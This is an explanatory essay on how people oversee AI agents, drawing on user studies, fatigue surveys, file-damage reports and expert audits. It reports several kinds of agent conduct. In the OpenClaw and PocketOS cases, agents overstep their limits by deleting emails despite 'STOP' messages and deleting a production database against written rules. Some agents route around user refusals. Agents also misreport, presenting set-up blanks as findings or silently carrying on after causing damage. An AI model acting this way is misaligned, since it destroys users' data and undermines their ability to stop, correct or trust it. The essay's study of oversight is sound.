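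They then watched 31 people in the United States use Operator or Manus, a general-purpose agent. In an hour-long video call, each person thought aloud while attempting two of three tasks: planning a three-day holiday, making slides for a talk, and deciding how to spend $2,000 on their own development. Twenty used generative AI daily or almost daily, but none had used an agent before.

Most participants completed the tasks, which the researchers had chosen to be simple, and liked the agents. Average usability scores ranged from 69.2 to 90.6 out of 100. Yet 14 of the 31 participants ran into at least one operational error, and many did not realise it. When Operator froze without a message, people blamed the website, their computer's security settings or themselves. One said, "I didn't realize it was failing." A satisfaction survey of the same people would have missed many of these problems.

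Shome and colleagues grouped the problems into five barriers. Products have since added features that address parts of each.

| Barrier | Example from the study | What products now offer |
|---|---|---|
| People could not tell what the agent could do | Some asked for only the first step, and the agent treated it as the whole task | Guides to delegating; links to outside services that reduce the need to sign in through the agent's browser |
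| Agents expected trust they had not earned | People did not want to hand over passwords | Permission modes, standing rules and source citations |
| Agents did not adapt to how people work | Removing some text from one slide seemed to take longer than making the other seven | Ways to interrupt the agent or change only a marked part of a document |
| Agents produced too much information | Logs scrolled past faster than people could read them | Progress panels and notifications |
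| Agents did not recognise their own limits | Operator kept trying slide-making websites that it could not control | Clarifying questions |

Products have made the most progress on the third barrier. One participant wanted "a pause button if it's going off the rails", and current agents let users stop or redirect them. The fourth barrier remains a problem. The technology-company staff who tested Magentic-UI in 2026 still found its trace repetitive and wordy.

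*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 73 experienced users and found that agents continuing to run without making progress was among the failures they had encountered most often.

Shome and colleagues also observed that agents use tools their users don't know, a difficulty that none of the new features solves. Both agents sometimes made slides by writing web-page code. One participant who saw the code became less confident of getting the right result but had no way to check.

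### Right-looking results from a laboratory

Passi and Singh based their four conditions of oversight partly on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. A team of biologists and computer scientists there was testing agents, including Claude Code and Codex, on tasks that resembled ordinary laboratory work. After each task, the team examined the output, logs and trace. Because these experts' job was to find out how agents fail, they probably checked more thoroughly than most office staff could.

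In one task, the agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved when a small light was on and when it was off. The laboratory's method is to calculate averages for each fly, then average those across the group. The agent instead used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly's speed happened to be close to the group average, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and the agent passed. The team found the shortcut only by reviewing the agent's steps. Passi and Singh quote the verdict that the result was "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

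The same shortcut could easily go unnoticed in an office. Suppose an agent estimates travel costs for ten branches by multiplying one branch's costs by ten. The total might be nearly right in March but badly wrong in April, when another branch holds a conference. An analyst who checked only the March total would have no reason to distrust the method.

The other case involved attaching labels to the wrong data. The agent had to label each moment of a fly's leg movement as planted or swinging, which meant aligning leg speeds with a separate record of when the fly was walking. The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, explained that errors can arise when an agent moves data between Python, which numbers the first item zero, and MATLAB, which numbers it one. An agent that overlooks the difference shifts every label by one video frame, yet the code runs without errors and the chart looks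 plausible. A similar office error would be a spreadsheet column that has slipped down a row, which puts every amount beside the wrong supplier but leaves the total correct.

Ryo's own first check was a chart of a fly's left and right front legs, which should alternate as it walks. If they don't, something has already gone wrong. The check takes seconds because Ryo knows how flies walk, but it would miss a one-frame shift, because the legs would still appear to alternate. Similarly, an accountant who knows how a supplier normally bills can quickly spot an unusual invoice but may miss an error that fits the usual pattern.

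The team also disagreed about how much of the method to put in the instructions, because detailed instructions might settle questions the agent was supposed to work out itself. In one small trial, the agent did slightly worse with brief instructions, but cost more to run with detailed ones.

### Who answers for a failure

Passi and Singh warn that users may become "moral crumple zones", a term from a 2019 article by Madeleine Clare Elish. A person in this position takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the companies that built or deployed the system, much as a car's crumple zone protects passengers by absorbing the force of a crash.

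The builder decides what the agent displays and chooses its default settings. The employer decides which systems the agent can reach and how long staff have to check its work. The user approves the result, and is therefore the nearest person to blame if it is wrong. OpenAI told users of ChatGPT's agent mode in 2025 that "you're always in control". Mitchell and colleagues argue that builders, employers and users should share the work of oversight, but that almost all of it falls on users, who are instructed in guidelines and on-screen messages to double-check everything.

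The laboratory cases support the claim that users often lack the means to prevent failure, because even specialists at first accepted the single-fly result. The cases do not show anyone taking the blame, since the team was testing agents and a failure was a useful finding.

Passi and Singh recommend that builders let users click on part of a result to see the steps and reasons behind it. They also recommend explaining what each setting does and when to use it, and adapting the information to the person. An expert doing high-stakes work might need detailed records, while a beginner might need alerts and a short summary. But the beginner could miss a mistake if the summary leaves out the choice that went wrong.

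They advise employers to secure access to the logs and the right to an independent assessment before adopting an agent, because a vendor may be less helpful after an accident. Employers should decide in advance what counts as an incident, and include cases where the agent used the wrong method but did no visible harm. They should also specify who may halt an agent, withdraw its access, order a rerun or contest a result, and treat these duties as part of those people's jobs.

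However, a person who sets an agent's goal should answer for some of the result. Mittal and colleagues point out that users define the task, grant the agent its authority and bear the consequences. They use this to explain why users are good judges of an agent's conduct, but it is also a reason to hold users partly responsible. If the finance employee tells the agent to match invoices on amount alone, or turns off every safeguard to leave early, it makes little sense to blame the vendor. An employee who never had to answer for the result would also have less reason to check it.

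Passi and Singh accept that oversight requires users, so the disagreement is mostly about how much blame users deserve. It seems fair to ask whether the employee could have known about the problem and had the time and authority to act. The employee would then be responsible for a careless instruction, the employer for a deadline that left two minutes to check 400 invoices, and the vendor for a screen that presented a guess as a confirmed match.

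### Programmers who can read the commands

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, researchers interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 more widely recruited ones, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions and oversight. These people can read the commands an agent proposes, which most office staff cannot. Respondents could choose several ways of overseeing an agent:

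| What practitioners said they do | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Interrupt, redirect or stop the agent as it works | 69.2% |
| Check the result at the end | 52.3% |
| Set limits in advance | 50.5% |
| Let the agent run with little active monitoring | 40.2% |
| Review changes step by step | 30.8% |

Letting an agent run can be sensible. One interviewee did so while the agent wrote tests inside a single folder, where it could do little damage. Another used the phrase "cross[ing] my fingers" to describe letting an agent run.

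Of the respondents, 42.1 percent said they sometimes read less of the agent's displayed reasoning, or skip it, because of lack of time, fatigue or too much information. One interviewee felt that following it closely turned a user into "more of a maintainer of AI". Another described having three hours to deliver some work, so they read none of the reasoning, tested the code and shipped it. These reasons don't depend on technical skill, so office staff probably share them. But when office workers skip the reasoning, they often have no equivalent of running the code to see whether it works.

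Practitioners gave inconsistent accounts of how careful they are. About 70 percent said they pay close attention to permissions, but only 47.7 percent said they read permission prompts carefully. A third said they skim the prompts, a fifth said they approve them by default, and a third said they have become less careful over time. Similarly, 73 percent of survey respondents believed they fully understood what their agents do, but almost half the interviewees, who had to explain their answers, described partial or no understanding.

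Many of the programmers also relied on keeping private material away from their agents, which office staff can't do. Nearly 59 percent said they would never give an agent access to email or other personal information, and 61.7 percent would never give it sensitive data. Programmers can often do this because their agents mainly need code, but an office agent that answers customers or prepares a payroll summary needs the material that most of these programmers would withhold.

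One interviewee refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued another way. The interviewee could not tell whether the new approach complied with the refusals. The study recommends letting users rule out a whole approach as well as a single action. In the invoice job, the employee could then forbid all contact with suppliers instead of rejecting one email and hoping the agent understood why.

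### Overseeing AI as a job

Employees who used to do a task and now check a system's work on it have a different job, which they may not like. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) held four workshops with 12 students and researchers in psychology and computer science, all of whom had grading experience. Each group of three met for two sessions of two hours.

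Participants first had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 written answers, or about 15 seconds each. Checking these grades resembles checking the invoice agent's matches, although the grading system was not an agent that plans and acts. Most people began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the system's. They soon found this slow and pointless, because they still had to read and judge everything. One participant explained that they had graded out of habit because the layout looked like an ordinary stack of exams.

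Participants reported feeling bored, tired, frustrated, stressed or useless. Some also felt responsible but didn't know how much of the responsibility was theirs. One told Faas and colleagues that a person had to answer for each grade, because the AI could not. Another looked for answers that had received too many points. This seemed efficient, but the participant felt bad about lowering students' marks. Someone else in the same group had a better experience looking for students whom the system might unfairly fail. Both were checking the same grades, so how people feel about oversight may depend partly on which errors they look for.

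The groups then designed their own screens. They wanted to sort answers by type or by the system's confidence, so they could start where their judgement was most needed. Two groups left out the "accept" button for individual answers because it encouraged people to grade each one again. They also suggested reminders to take breaks and a way to share odd answers with colleagues. Most of these ideas could be used in an invoice screen, though sorting by confidence would put the agent's confident mistakes at the bottom of the list.

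Supervisors' authority mattered as well as layout. A clerk who must approve every match but cannot change the matching rule has a tedious job and little power to improve the result. Faas and colleagues draw on the results and on job design research to recommend that supervisors have a clear role and, where the task allows, choose what to review, when to review it and how to intervene.

Some participants wanted to discuss answers and share responsibility with the system as they would with a colleague. Faas and colleagues warn that a humanlike system may make people more biased. In finance, it could also make a user's check of their own agent's work feel like a second person's approval.

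### Mental fatigue from supervising AI

In March 2026, researchers from Boston Consulting Group and the University of California, Riverside, gave the name "AI brain fry" to mental exhaustion from using or overseeing AI. BCG's *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (2026) reports a sample of 1,488 US workers at large companies. Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reports that 14 percent of those who used AI said they had experienced it.

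The question covered fatigue from excessive use of, interaction with or oversight of AI tools "beyond one's cognitive capacity". It therefore grouped supervising AI with all other uses, and relied on respondents to identify what had tired them. The word "ever" in the question meant that a single episode counted the same as daily exhaustion.

Other questions were about oversight specifically. According to Rogelberg (2026), in *'AI brain fry' is real*, people whose AI work needed a lot of oversight reported 14 percent more mental effort, 12 percent more mental fatigue and 19 percent more information overload. Rogelberg's example of high oversight is reading and interpreting text that a model wrote, and the example of lower oversight is an agent completing administrative tasks, so these figures do not show that agents are more tiring than chat assistants. People who handed routine work to AI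 could even feel less fatigue.

The strain seems to occur when people have too much to follow. Axios reports that the people most at risk of it used multiple tools or oversaw multiple agents. Workers reported being more productive with up to three AI tools and much less so with four or more. A finance director described going back and forth with AI until "I couldn't even comprehend if what I had created even made sense". Someone in that state could hardly judge whether a budget prepared by an agent was right.

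ITPro reports rates of 26 percent in marketing, 19 percent in human resources, 18 percent in software development and about 9 percent in management. Managers may find work with AI less tiring, or they may do less of it.

Among people who reported brain fry, 34 percent intended to leave their employer, compared with 25 percent of the rest. The survey can't establish that AI caused the difference, because a demanding job could lead to both heavy AI use and a wish to leave. Brain fry was less common where managers provided training and support, though better managers may also run less exhausting teams.

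*AI reshapes jobs while increasing mental demands* (Malinga, 2026) reports on a later BCG survey of 11,749 white-collar employees in 14 countries, which found that AI improved people's experience of work but also made the work more mentally demanding.

Eberly reports in *The AI Cleanup Crew Is Getting Tired* that 6,000 full-time workers surveyed in the United States, Britain and Australia spent an average of 6.4 hours a week on what the software company Glean calls "botsitting". This includes giving AI the background it needs and reviewing and correcting its output. Glean, which sells workplace AI, ran the survey with university researchers between December 2025 and January 2026.

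Workers in the Glean survey said AI saved them roughly 11 hours a week, according to the Miami Herald's *AI is cutting hours of office work*. It is unclear whether they had already subtracted the time they spent botsitting. Paul Leonardi, who co-wrote the study, said most people don't realise how long they spend working on the tools to get those savings.

### What people report and what they miss

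Only the people doing the work can explain that they didn't read an agent's reasoning because of a deadline, or that they check extreme cases because they can't check everything. But they cannot report an error they never noticed, so someone whose agent sent a confidential file to the wrong person might honestly tell a researcher that this had never happened.

Mittal and colleagues found signs of this problem. They built a list of 23 kinds of failure from 163,487 Reddit posts, most of them in communities about coding or running AI models, then presented scenarios to their 73 experienced users. The failures people rated most severe were also the ones they thought hardest to notice. Fewer people had encountered exposure of sensitive information than any other failure, which could mean that it is rare or that people seldom find out.

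People's accounts of their own habits can be unreliable too. For *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), Ma, Koedinger and colleagues surveyed 20 designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists, then watched each work with an agent. Participants had 30 minutes to build a model that predicted which employees would leave a company. The data did not record who had left, as the instructions stated.

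Without guidance, the agent invented a record of which workers had left, based on the same information it then used to predict departures. For example, if it assumed that everyone who worked fewer than 30 hours a week had left, and then predicted departures from working hours, its predictions would match the invented record almost every time but show nothing about who actually leaves. Of the 15 participants who submitted a working model, 11 submitted one with this flaw.

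In a small study by Ma and colleagues, people's stated willingness to delegate was only weakly related to how involved they stayed. Their behavior mattered more. Those who delegated more finished more of the task but were more likely to submit invalid work, while experts often finished less because they stopped to examine the agent's assumptions. The researchers present these results as ideas for further testing.

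Participants who trusted the agent more felt more confident, more satisfied and less mentally strained, but their work was no better. This makes the surveys on fatigue harder to interpret. If a finance team reports that supervising its agent has become less tiring, the agent may have become easier to check, or the team may be checking it less.

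## Incident reports and expert audits

Incident reports, like interviews and surveys, miss errors that nobody noticed, but they describe particular failures in detail, often including the commands and messages on the person's screen. Expert audits can find these unnoticed errors because someone who knows the field checks an agent's work by hand, whether or not anything seems wrong.

### Reports of damaged files

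In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports of AI agents misusing files, collected from February 2024 to March 2026. ("YOLO mode" is programmers' slang for letting an agent run without asking permission.) Of these, 205 came from the GitHub pages where people report software faults, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a database of security flaws. They excluded duplicates and cases in which the user had explicitly requested the destructive action. In total, 158 reports describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate a possible attack, and 83 describe a weakness not shown to have caused harm.

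The researchers studied 100 reports by hand, then had an agent label all 290 and reviewed its output. Their figures therefore depend partly on how well they supervised the agent, though they could compare its labels with their own on the first 100.

Most reports had more than one cause. The model contributed to 168, for example by doing more than the user asked, and the software around the model contributed to 218 by failing to prevent the damage. Problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had let actions run without approval. In 31, the approval prompt did not give the user enough information to decide, and a few involved both problems. The reports are therefore better evidence of people turning approval prompts off than of how carefully people read them.

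Zhong and colleagues blame the number of prompts, which can reach hundreds in a session, but protections that get in the way of ordinary work have the same effect. One person turned off delete protection in Cursor, a coding tool, so the agent could delete duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90 percent of the project.

In reports that recorded whether the user noticed the harm, 83 percent of users noticed immediately, 10 percent noticed later and 8 percent never did. The 83 percent figure is almost certainly too high for ordinary work, because people mostly report harm they have noticed. Security researchers reported the cases that users missed. In 68 percent of the reports that recorded the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong.

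The reports don't provide a failure rate or a basis for ranking products. Claude Code appears in 97 reports and Codex in 61, but the difference could just reflect how many people use each product and how readily they complain.

### How a short command hides what it does

Suppose an agent requests permission to run `python3 setup.py`. This command runs the program in the file setup.py, but the permission prompt doesn't show the program's code. The program might install software, or it might delete a folder and send a password to a stranger. To find out, the person would have to read the code in that file and in any other programs it starts.

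In one report, an agent trying to delete a file named "~" instead deleted the user's home folder, where most people keep their documents. On a command line, "~" normally stands for that folder, and the agent had not marked it as an ordinary file name. Anyone asked to approve the command would have needed to know the convention and notice that the mark was missing.

Longer commands are hard to read because they contain so much detail. Zhong and colleagues show a Codex approval prompt for a request to change one word in one file. The prompt displays a dense script that checks whether the file exists, changes the word and searches the file afterwards. It also includes an option to turn off approval for `sed -i`, a command that edits files directly, but this would exempt far more than this one edit.

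An agent can delete a file in many ways, so blocking dangerous commands by name does not solve the problem. Zhong and colleagues built a system that holds an agent's changes aside and lists the files it added, modified, deleted or renamed, so the user can accept or discard them. In 11 test tasks with hidden side effects, the agents noticed and undid the damage in eight, and the system held the other changes for the user to decide on. An accountant could see from the list that 40 invoices had been deleted, without reading any commands. But the list would show the payment file only as a new file, so it would not reveal a wrong account number.

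### An inbox deleted despite an instruction to ask first

Summer Yue directs "superintelligence alignment and safety research" at Meta, according to Fortune (2026). In February 2026 she was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that ran on her Mac mini and took instructions from her phone.

Yue had tried the agent on a small trial inbox for weeks, and it had worked well. She had also deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in its files, according to her replies quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. Most users would prepare less than this, but she had still seen only how the agent handled a small inbox.

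She then gave it access to her real inbox and told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but not to act until she said so. According to her explanation, reproduced in Willison (2026), the inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software shortens the earlier conversation to make room for more. The shortened version left out her instruction. Yue does not seem to have known this at the time, since in her first message in the screenshot she posted, sent at 6:00 pm, she asks what is going on. Zhong and colleagues found instructions lost in this way in 28 of their reports.

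By then Yue could see what the agent was doing. The chat displayed its commands, including one labelled a "nuclear option" that would trash everything older than 15 February unless it was on a list to keep. She replied "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but the agent kept deleting. She had to run to the computer to shut down its processes, and by that point it had deleted hundreds of emails.

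PC Gamer quotes a reply to Yue on X saying that the word "stop" by itself would have halted the agent. If that is right, Yue had an emergency stop, but unlike a button, it looked like ordinary conversation and worked only if she used the exact wording.

Yue called it a "rookie mistake" and said that weeks of success had made her overconfident. Her account of the cause is plausible but not certain, because she also wondered whether she had missed one of the "be proactive" instructions. Afterwards, the agent saved a rule in its memory to show a plan and get approval before acting. Yan, who cites what is evidently the same incident, notes that an instruction in ordinary language is not necessarily an enforced limit, and the new rule was another such instruction. If Yue had connected the agent to her email without permission to delete anything, that limit would have survived compaction.

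### A database deleted in nine seconds

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. About 30 hours after the company lost its database, its founder, Jer Crane, described the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Railway, which hosted the database, gave its own account a few days later. Each had reasons to emphasise the other's mistakes, but they agree on the main events.

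On Friday 24 April 2026, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of its system used for testing. Crane therefore had some reason to think a mistake would do little harm. The agent also had written rules against running destructive commands unless the user asked for them.

The agent found that some login details did not match and decided to fix this by deleting a volume, which is a unit of storage. This required a token, a kind of password for software, which the agent found in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it could also delete data. Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to restrict such tokens. Abdelwahab, replying for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that tokens with narrower permissions existed but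 concedes that the set-up process did not make the choice obvious. On either account, Crane could not have judged the risk from what Railway displayed.

The agent then sent Railway a single request, and Railway deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. It took nine seconds. Crane describes no point at which a person could have refused. A permission prompt might have prevented the deletion, since even someone who couldn't read the code might have wondered why repairing a login involved deleting anything. But the request identified the volume only by a string of letters and numbers, so they would not have known from it that the volume held the live customer data.

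Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes but could not restore the data. The backups seemed to be gone too, and the newest usable copy was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect rental cars, and the counter staff had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the rental companies reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. The counter staff had not delegated anything to an agent and could not see or stop this one, but they had to deal with the consequences.

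Railway later recovered all the data. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable. A person who deleted a volume through Railway's website already had 48 hours to undo it, but a program that sent the request directly did not. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), dated 1 May, announced that programs would get the same 48 hours. This protects customers even if nobody is watching the agent. Crane also wanted Railway to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete alone, such as a reply to a text message.

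When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it listed the rules it had broken and said it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test system. This answer is weak evidence of why the agent acted, though Crane treats it as a confession. The agent wrote it afterwards, in response to a question that assumed fault. The record of the request is much stronger evidence of what the agent did.

Yue and Crane both worked in technology. Yue could read the agent's commands and knew how to shut it down at the computer, and Crane could trace the deletion to a particular token. An office manager in Yue's position might have watched the emails disappear without knowing what else to try, though few office managers have a token on their computer that can delete a company's database.

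### Errors that people signed or released

The best-documented failures in professional work are less dramatic and mostly involve chatbots rather than agents. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal court in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in June 2023 over a filing that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. Steven Schwartz, who did the research, had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real and accepted its answer. Peter LoDuca signed the filing without checking the cases.

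LoDuca's signature made it look as if a second person had reviewed the research. The airline's lawyers found the error by searching for the cases, which required no special expertise. LoDuca had not searched for them. If an agent researched and drafted a filing by itself, the person signing it would have the same duty to verify it but would have seen even less of the work.

The errors in a case from government operations took more knowledge to spot. In October 2025, Deloitte agreed to repay part of its fee of about A$440,000 for a report on the computer system that Australia uses to penalise welfare recipients who miss their obligations. The report cited publications that do not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte's corrected version disclosed that it had used a GPT-4o tool, but this does not establish whether an agent was involved. Christopher Rudge,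 an academic at the University of Sydney, became suspicious of a reference that would have looked ordinary to most readers. It attributed a book to a law professor whose work he knew, on a subject outside that professor's field.

### Checking a finished study by hand

Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, tried delegating a whole research paper. In 2020 Hall and three colleagues had found that turnout rose slightly and neither party gained much advantage when counties in California, Utah and Washington began mailing every voter a ballot. In January 2026 Hall had Claude Code repeat that analysis and extend it to the elections of 2020, 2022 and 2024. The agent took less than an hour, testing each stage and reporting back before starting the next. Hall told the podcast host Matt Grossmann that he had almost nothing to do except tell it to continue (*Can AI 'vibe research' replace social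 science?*, 2026).

Graham Straus, a doctoral student at the University of California, Los Angeles, then did the extension again by hand. The audit, Straus and Hall (2026), in *How Accurately Did Claude Code Replicate and Extend A Published Political Science*, paper, found that the agent had reproduced the original estimates exactly. The new material had several faults:

| Fault | What it took to find it |
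|---|---|
| Six statewide races in Utah and Washington were missing | Comparing the data with a list of elections |
| The agent skipped a comparison of earlier and later periods | Rereading the instructions |
| It counted turnout from presidential votes only | Comparing its definition with the original paper's |
| It listed one California county as adopting the policy too early | Finding a press release from the county |
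| It did not mention that California law had changed | Knowing the state's election law |
| Its additional analyses were weak | Knowing what good research in the field looks like |

A careful office worker with a checklist could have caught the first two errors. The wrong county was harder to catch, and Straus initially made the same mistake because the official website was confusing. Two people who check the same misleading source can both reach the same wrong answer.

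The error caused by the change in the law took the most expertise to spot. In the original study, a county counted as having universal postal voting once it had adopted a particular state programme, and the agent kept using that definition. But California sent every voter a ballot in 2020 and later made this permanent, so from then on every county had universal postal voting, whether or not it had adopted the programme. The agent had followed its instructions correctly, but the facts behind them had changed. Hall thought most human research assistants would have done the same.

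Straus and Hall conclude that the mistakes barely affected the main results, which is true of the missing elections and the miscoded county. The agent estimated that postal voting raised the Democratic vote share by 0.3 percentage points, and Straus's corrected data gave 0.4. When Straus also counted every California county from 2020 onwards, the estimate rose to 0.9. All three estimates are small and imprecise, so the political conclusion may not change, but correcting the fault that took a specialist to see changed the estimate more than correcting the others did.

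Hall has worked on election administration for years and was well placed to catch the error. But when the agent stopped between stages, it reported that its code worked and asked whether to go on, which did not draw on Hall's knowledge. Straus caught the error by gathering 611 county results and asking how each should be classified, which must have taken far longer than the agent's hour. Hall also called the project close to a best case for an agent, since it had a published method to copy and well-organised public data.

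### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, gives models tasks that its staff do regularly, such as planning research and designing graphics, and grades the results against the requirements it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reports that the two best models met 65 percent of those requirements on average, but that Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if an employee had submitted it.

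GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and gave them too little room to write their answers, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those blanks as an important finding about what the models could do. Anyone could see the blanks in the data, but only a reader who knew how such experiments work would have suspected that the set-up caused them. Similarly, an office agent might report that a fifth of suppliers ignored a request when its emails to them had never been delivered. It took less expertise to notice that Claude Fable 5.1 had put too much into one chart for an ordinary reader to follow easily.

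Newer models fell short too. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models, including the two in the title, met Epoch's standard for employees. The tests slightly understate what the models can do, because Epoch had dropped a basic charting task that Fable 5.1 usually got right. Epoch now partly automates that work. The tasks also come from a single research group with demanding standards, and a company might accept a rougher draft of a weekly report.

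In the tests published in October, the models generally did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended work that involved judgement. Hong and colleagues add that such output can help, but that a person still has to evaluate it and fix each mistake.
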